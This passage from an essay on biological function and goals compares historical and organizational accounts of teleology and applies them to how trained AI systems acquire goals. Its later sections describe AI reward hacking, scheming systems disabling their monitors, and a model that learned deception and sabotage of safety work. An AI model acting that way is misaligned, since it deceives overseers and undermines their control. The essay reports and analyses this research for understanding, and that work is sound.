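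On Millikan's theory, the kimu's brain state means that there are no snorf around, and on Neander's it means that something is red. Pietroski pointed out that if we planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them. So their liking for red is a better guide to where the kimu will go than the effect that selection favored. A defender of Millikan's interpretation can say that avoiding predators is a better reason for climbing a hill. It is certainly a better explanation of why there are so many kimu that climb hills, but that is a different question from why a particular kimu climbs one.

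### Swampman and the self-maintaining organism

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined in 1987 that a freak accident in a swamp produced an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, would greet Davidson's friends and go home to Davidson's house. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on the selected-effects theory his heart isn't for pumping. Many philosophers also base the content of thoughts on functions. On the usual versions of this approach, called teleosemantics, Swampman has no beliefs or desires. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey in which this case was the main reason the author's colleagues didn't accept the approach.

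Neander replied that we are used to complicated organs having a history of selection, so we wrongly attribute functions to Swampman's organs. She and Millikan also compared their theories with the discovery that water is H₂O. People in 1700 could easily imagine water made of something else, but they were wrong to think it possible. David Papineau instead thought teleosemantics told us what beliefs and desires are in the actual world, so an imaginary creature could have them in some other way. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (Lalor 1998) tries to keep what is essential to the historical approach while allowing that Swampman's states come to have content.

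The missing history doesn't matter for prediction. If Swampman is hungry and there is food in the fridge, we should expect him to open the fridge. If a random number generator happened to produce all the numerical settings of a trained chess program, the resulting program would win as many games as the original. We couldn't explain its good moves by saying training had favored them, but we could still predict that it would win.

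Some philosophers therefore look for goals in how an organism works now. Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich defended this view in *What Makes Biological Organisation Teleological?* (2017). The heart moves blood, the blood feeds the other organs, and those organs keep the heart supplied. Each part helps maintain the conditions the others need, and on this organizational account the organism's goal is to keep the whole arrangement going. Swampman's heart then has a function from its first beat, but the sound it makes has none, because the sound doesn't help maintain anything. The rock has no goal because it does no work to keep itself in existence.

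A candle flame is a harder case because its heat melts the wax that feeds it. Defenders of the account usually answer that a flame is too simple because it has no distinct parts that maintain one another. Reproduction is a bigger problem for the account. A Pacific salmon dies after it spawns, and spawning does nothing to keep it alive. We could treat parents and offspring as one continuing system, but then we would need a reason to draw the system's boundary there.

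This account answers the triviality objection, but with a much narrower idea than optimization. Chess programs and homing torpedoes don't repair or feed themselves, so in this sense winning games and hitting ships aren't their own goals. Someone who says a chess program optimizes for winning isn't claiming that winning keeps the program in existence.

### Training objectives and learned goals

A trained AI system's history should be easier to study than a frog's, because developers write down the system's training objective. Training repeatedly adjusts the system's numerical settings, called weights, to improve its score on that objective. The trained system may not pursue that objective, even though the view that targets come from history seems to imply that it does.

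*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) warns that training may produce a system that searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own, and that this objective can differ from the one used to train it. Suppose developers reward a robot for clean floors, and it learns the goal of collecting dirt. On a dirty floor, both goals lead to the same behavior. But the robot could also collect dirt by vacuuming the soil out of a potted plant.

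Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) criticized the related assumption that a system trained with rewards will want reward. In one of the simplest methods of reinforcement learning, the rule for changing the weights is

new weights = old weights + η · R · ∇ log π(a | s).

Here R is the reward that followed action a in situation s, and η is a small number that scales the step. The last factor is the direction of weight change that makes action a more likely in situation s. A reward of 2 moves the weights twice as far as a reward of 1, and a reward of 0 leaves them unchanged. The system itself needn't have any information about R.

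Turner gave the example of somebody who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Pressing the button strengthens whatever computations led to the action, and those are probably about trash and cans rather than buttons. He allowed that some system might come to want reward, but thought one couldn't infer this from the use of rewards in training.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives a clear example of the gap. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skillfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the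 training levels greatly reduced the problem.

By Sober's test, training in this game selected for getting the coin, because touching the coin caused the reward and reaching the right end didn't. Running right spread through training because it led to the coin, just as climbing hills spread among the kimu because it kept them away from the snorf. We can therefore say that running right had the function of getting coins. But to predict what the agent would do when the coin moved, we needed to know that it ran right.

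In another test, the researchers trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents usually chose the gem. For *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze and tested them in more than 10 million episodes. They concluded that the agents had learned to detect the goal through one of the color channels in the image. Changing only the random seed, the number that determines the chance events in a training run, could change an agent's preference. So even a complete description of the objective and the training procedure may not determine which preference an agent learns.

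The experiments used small networks in simple games, so they can't show how often the same thing happens in larger systems. But they refute the idea that training on an objective is enough to make it the system's goal.

### Three motives for the same behavior

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025) applied this kind of reasoning to more capable systems. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains how it works. For each pattern of thinking that could control an AI's actions, we ask what those actions would lead to during training, and whether the results would make training keep that pattern. Patterns that cause their own selection are more likely to influence what the AI does once people are using it.

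Three kinds of pattern do well by this standard. A fitness-seeker pursues reward, or the influence that comes from surviving training, for its own sake. A schemer pursues influence as a means to some other long-term goal. A kludge is a collection of narrower aims that happened to be rewarded in training, such as flattering users or writing code that passes only the tests it will face.

If one way of behaving gets the best results in training, the best-adapted pattern of each kind will behave that way. All three will cheat on a coding test when cheating scores highest. Later, a schemer that sees a chance to gain lasting power may disable the software that monitors it, whereas a kludge of habits from coding tests probably won't pursue such an unfamiliar plan. Training can remove wasteful behavior like circular trades without favoring any of these motives over the others.

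The follow-up post calls the model quite predictive, at least for the short to medium term, but does not measure its accuracy. It also says the model leaves out what an AI might conclude by reflecting on its own aims, which could matter most. Much of human motivation comes from culture rather than from behavior that helped our distant ancestors. The motives of AI systems may also change after training if they acquire better memories and communicate more with one another.

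In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model on programming tasks in which it could earn rewards by cheating. It learned to cheat, and in other tests it was also deceptive and tried to sabotage work on AI safety. The researchers then repeated the training with a line in the instructions that made cheating acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99 percent of the time, but the other misbehavior fell by 75 to 90 percent. Training that rewarded the same cheating thus taught the model different things depending on the instructions.

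*From personas to intentions* proposes inferring the principles a model implicitly follows from its behavior, its explanations and traces of its internal processing. The paper compares this to inverse reinforcement learning, and it is difficult for the same reason, because many sets of principles will fit the behavior equally well. Training records can narrow the list by showing which aims would have been rewarded, and the internal traces may narrow it further.

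A system's history can settle what it was selected for, and an observer can't change that by inventing a better-fitting target later. But what the system pursues now depends on its present dispositions. To find out what the CoinRun agent was pursuing, researchers had to move the coin from where it had been during training.
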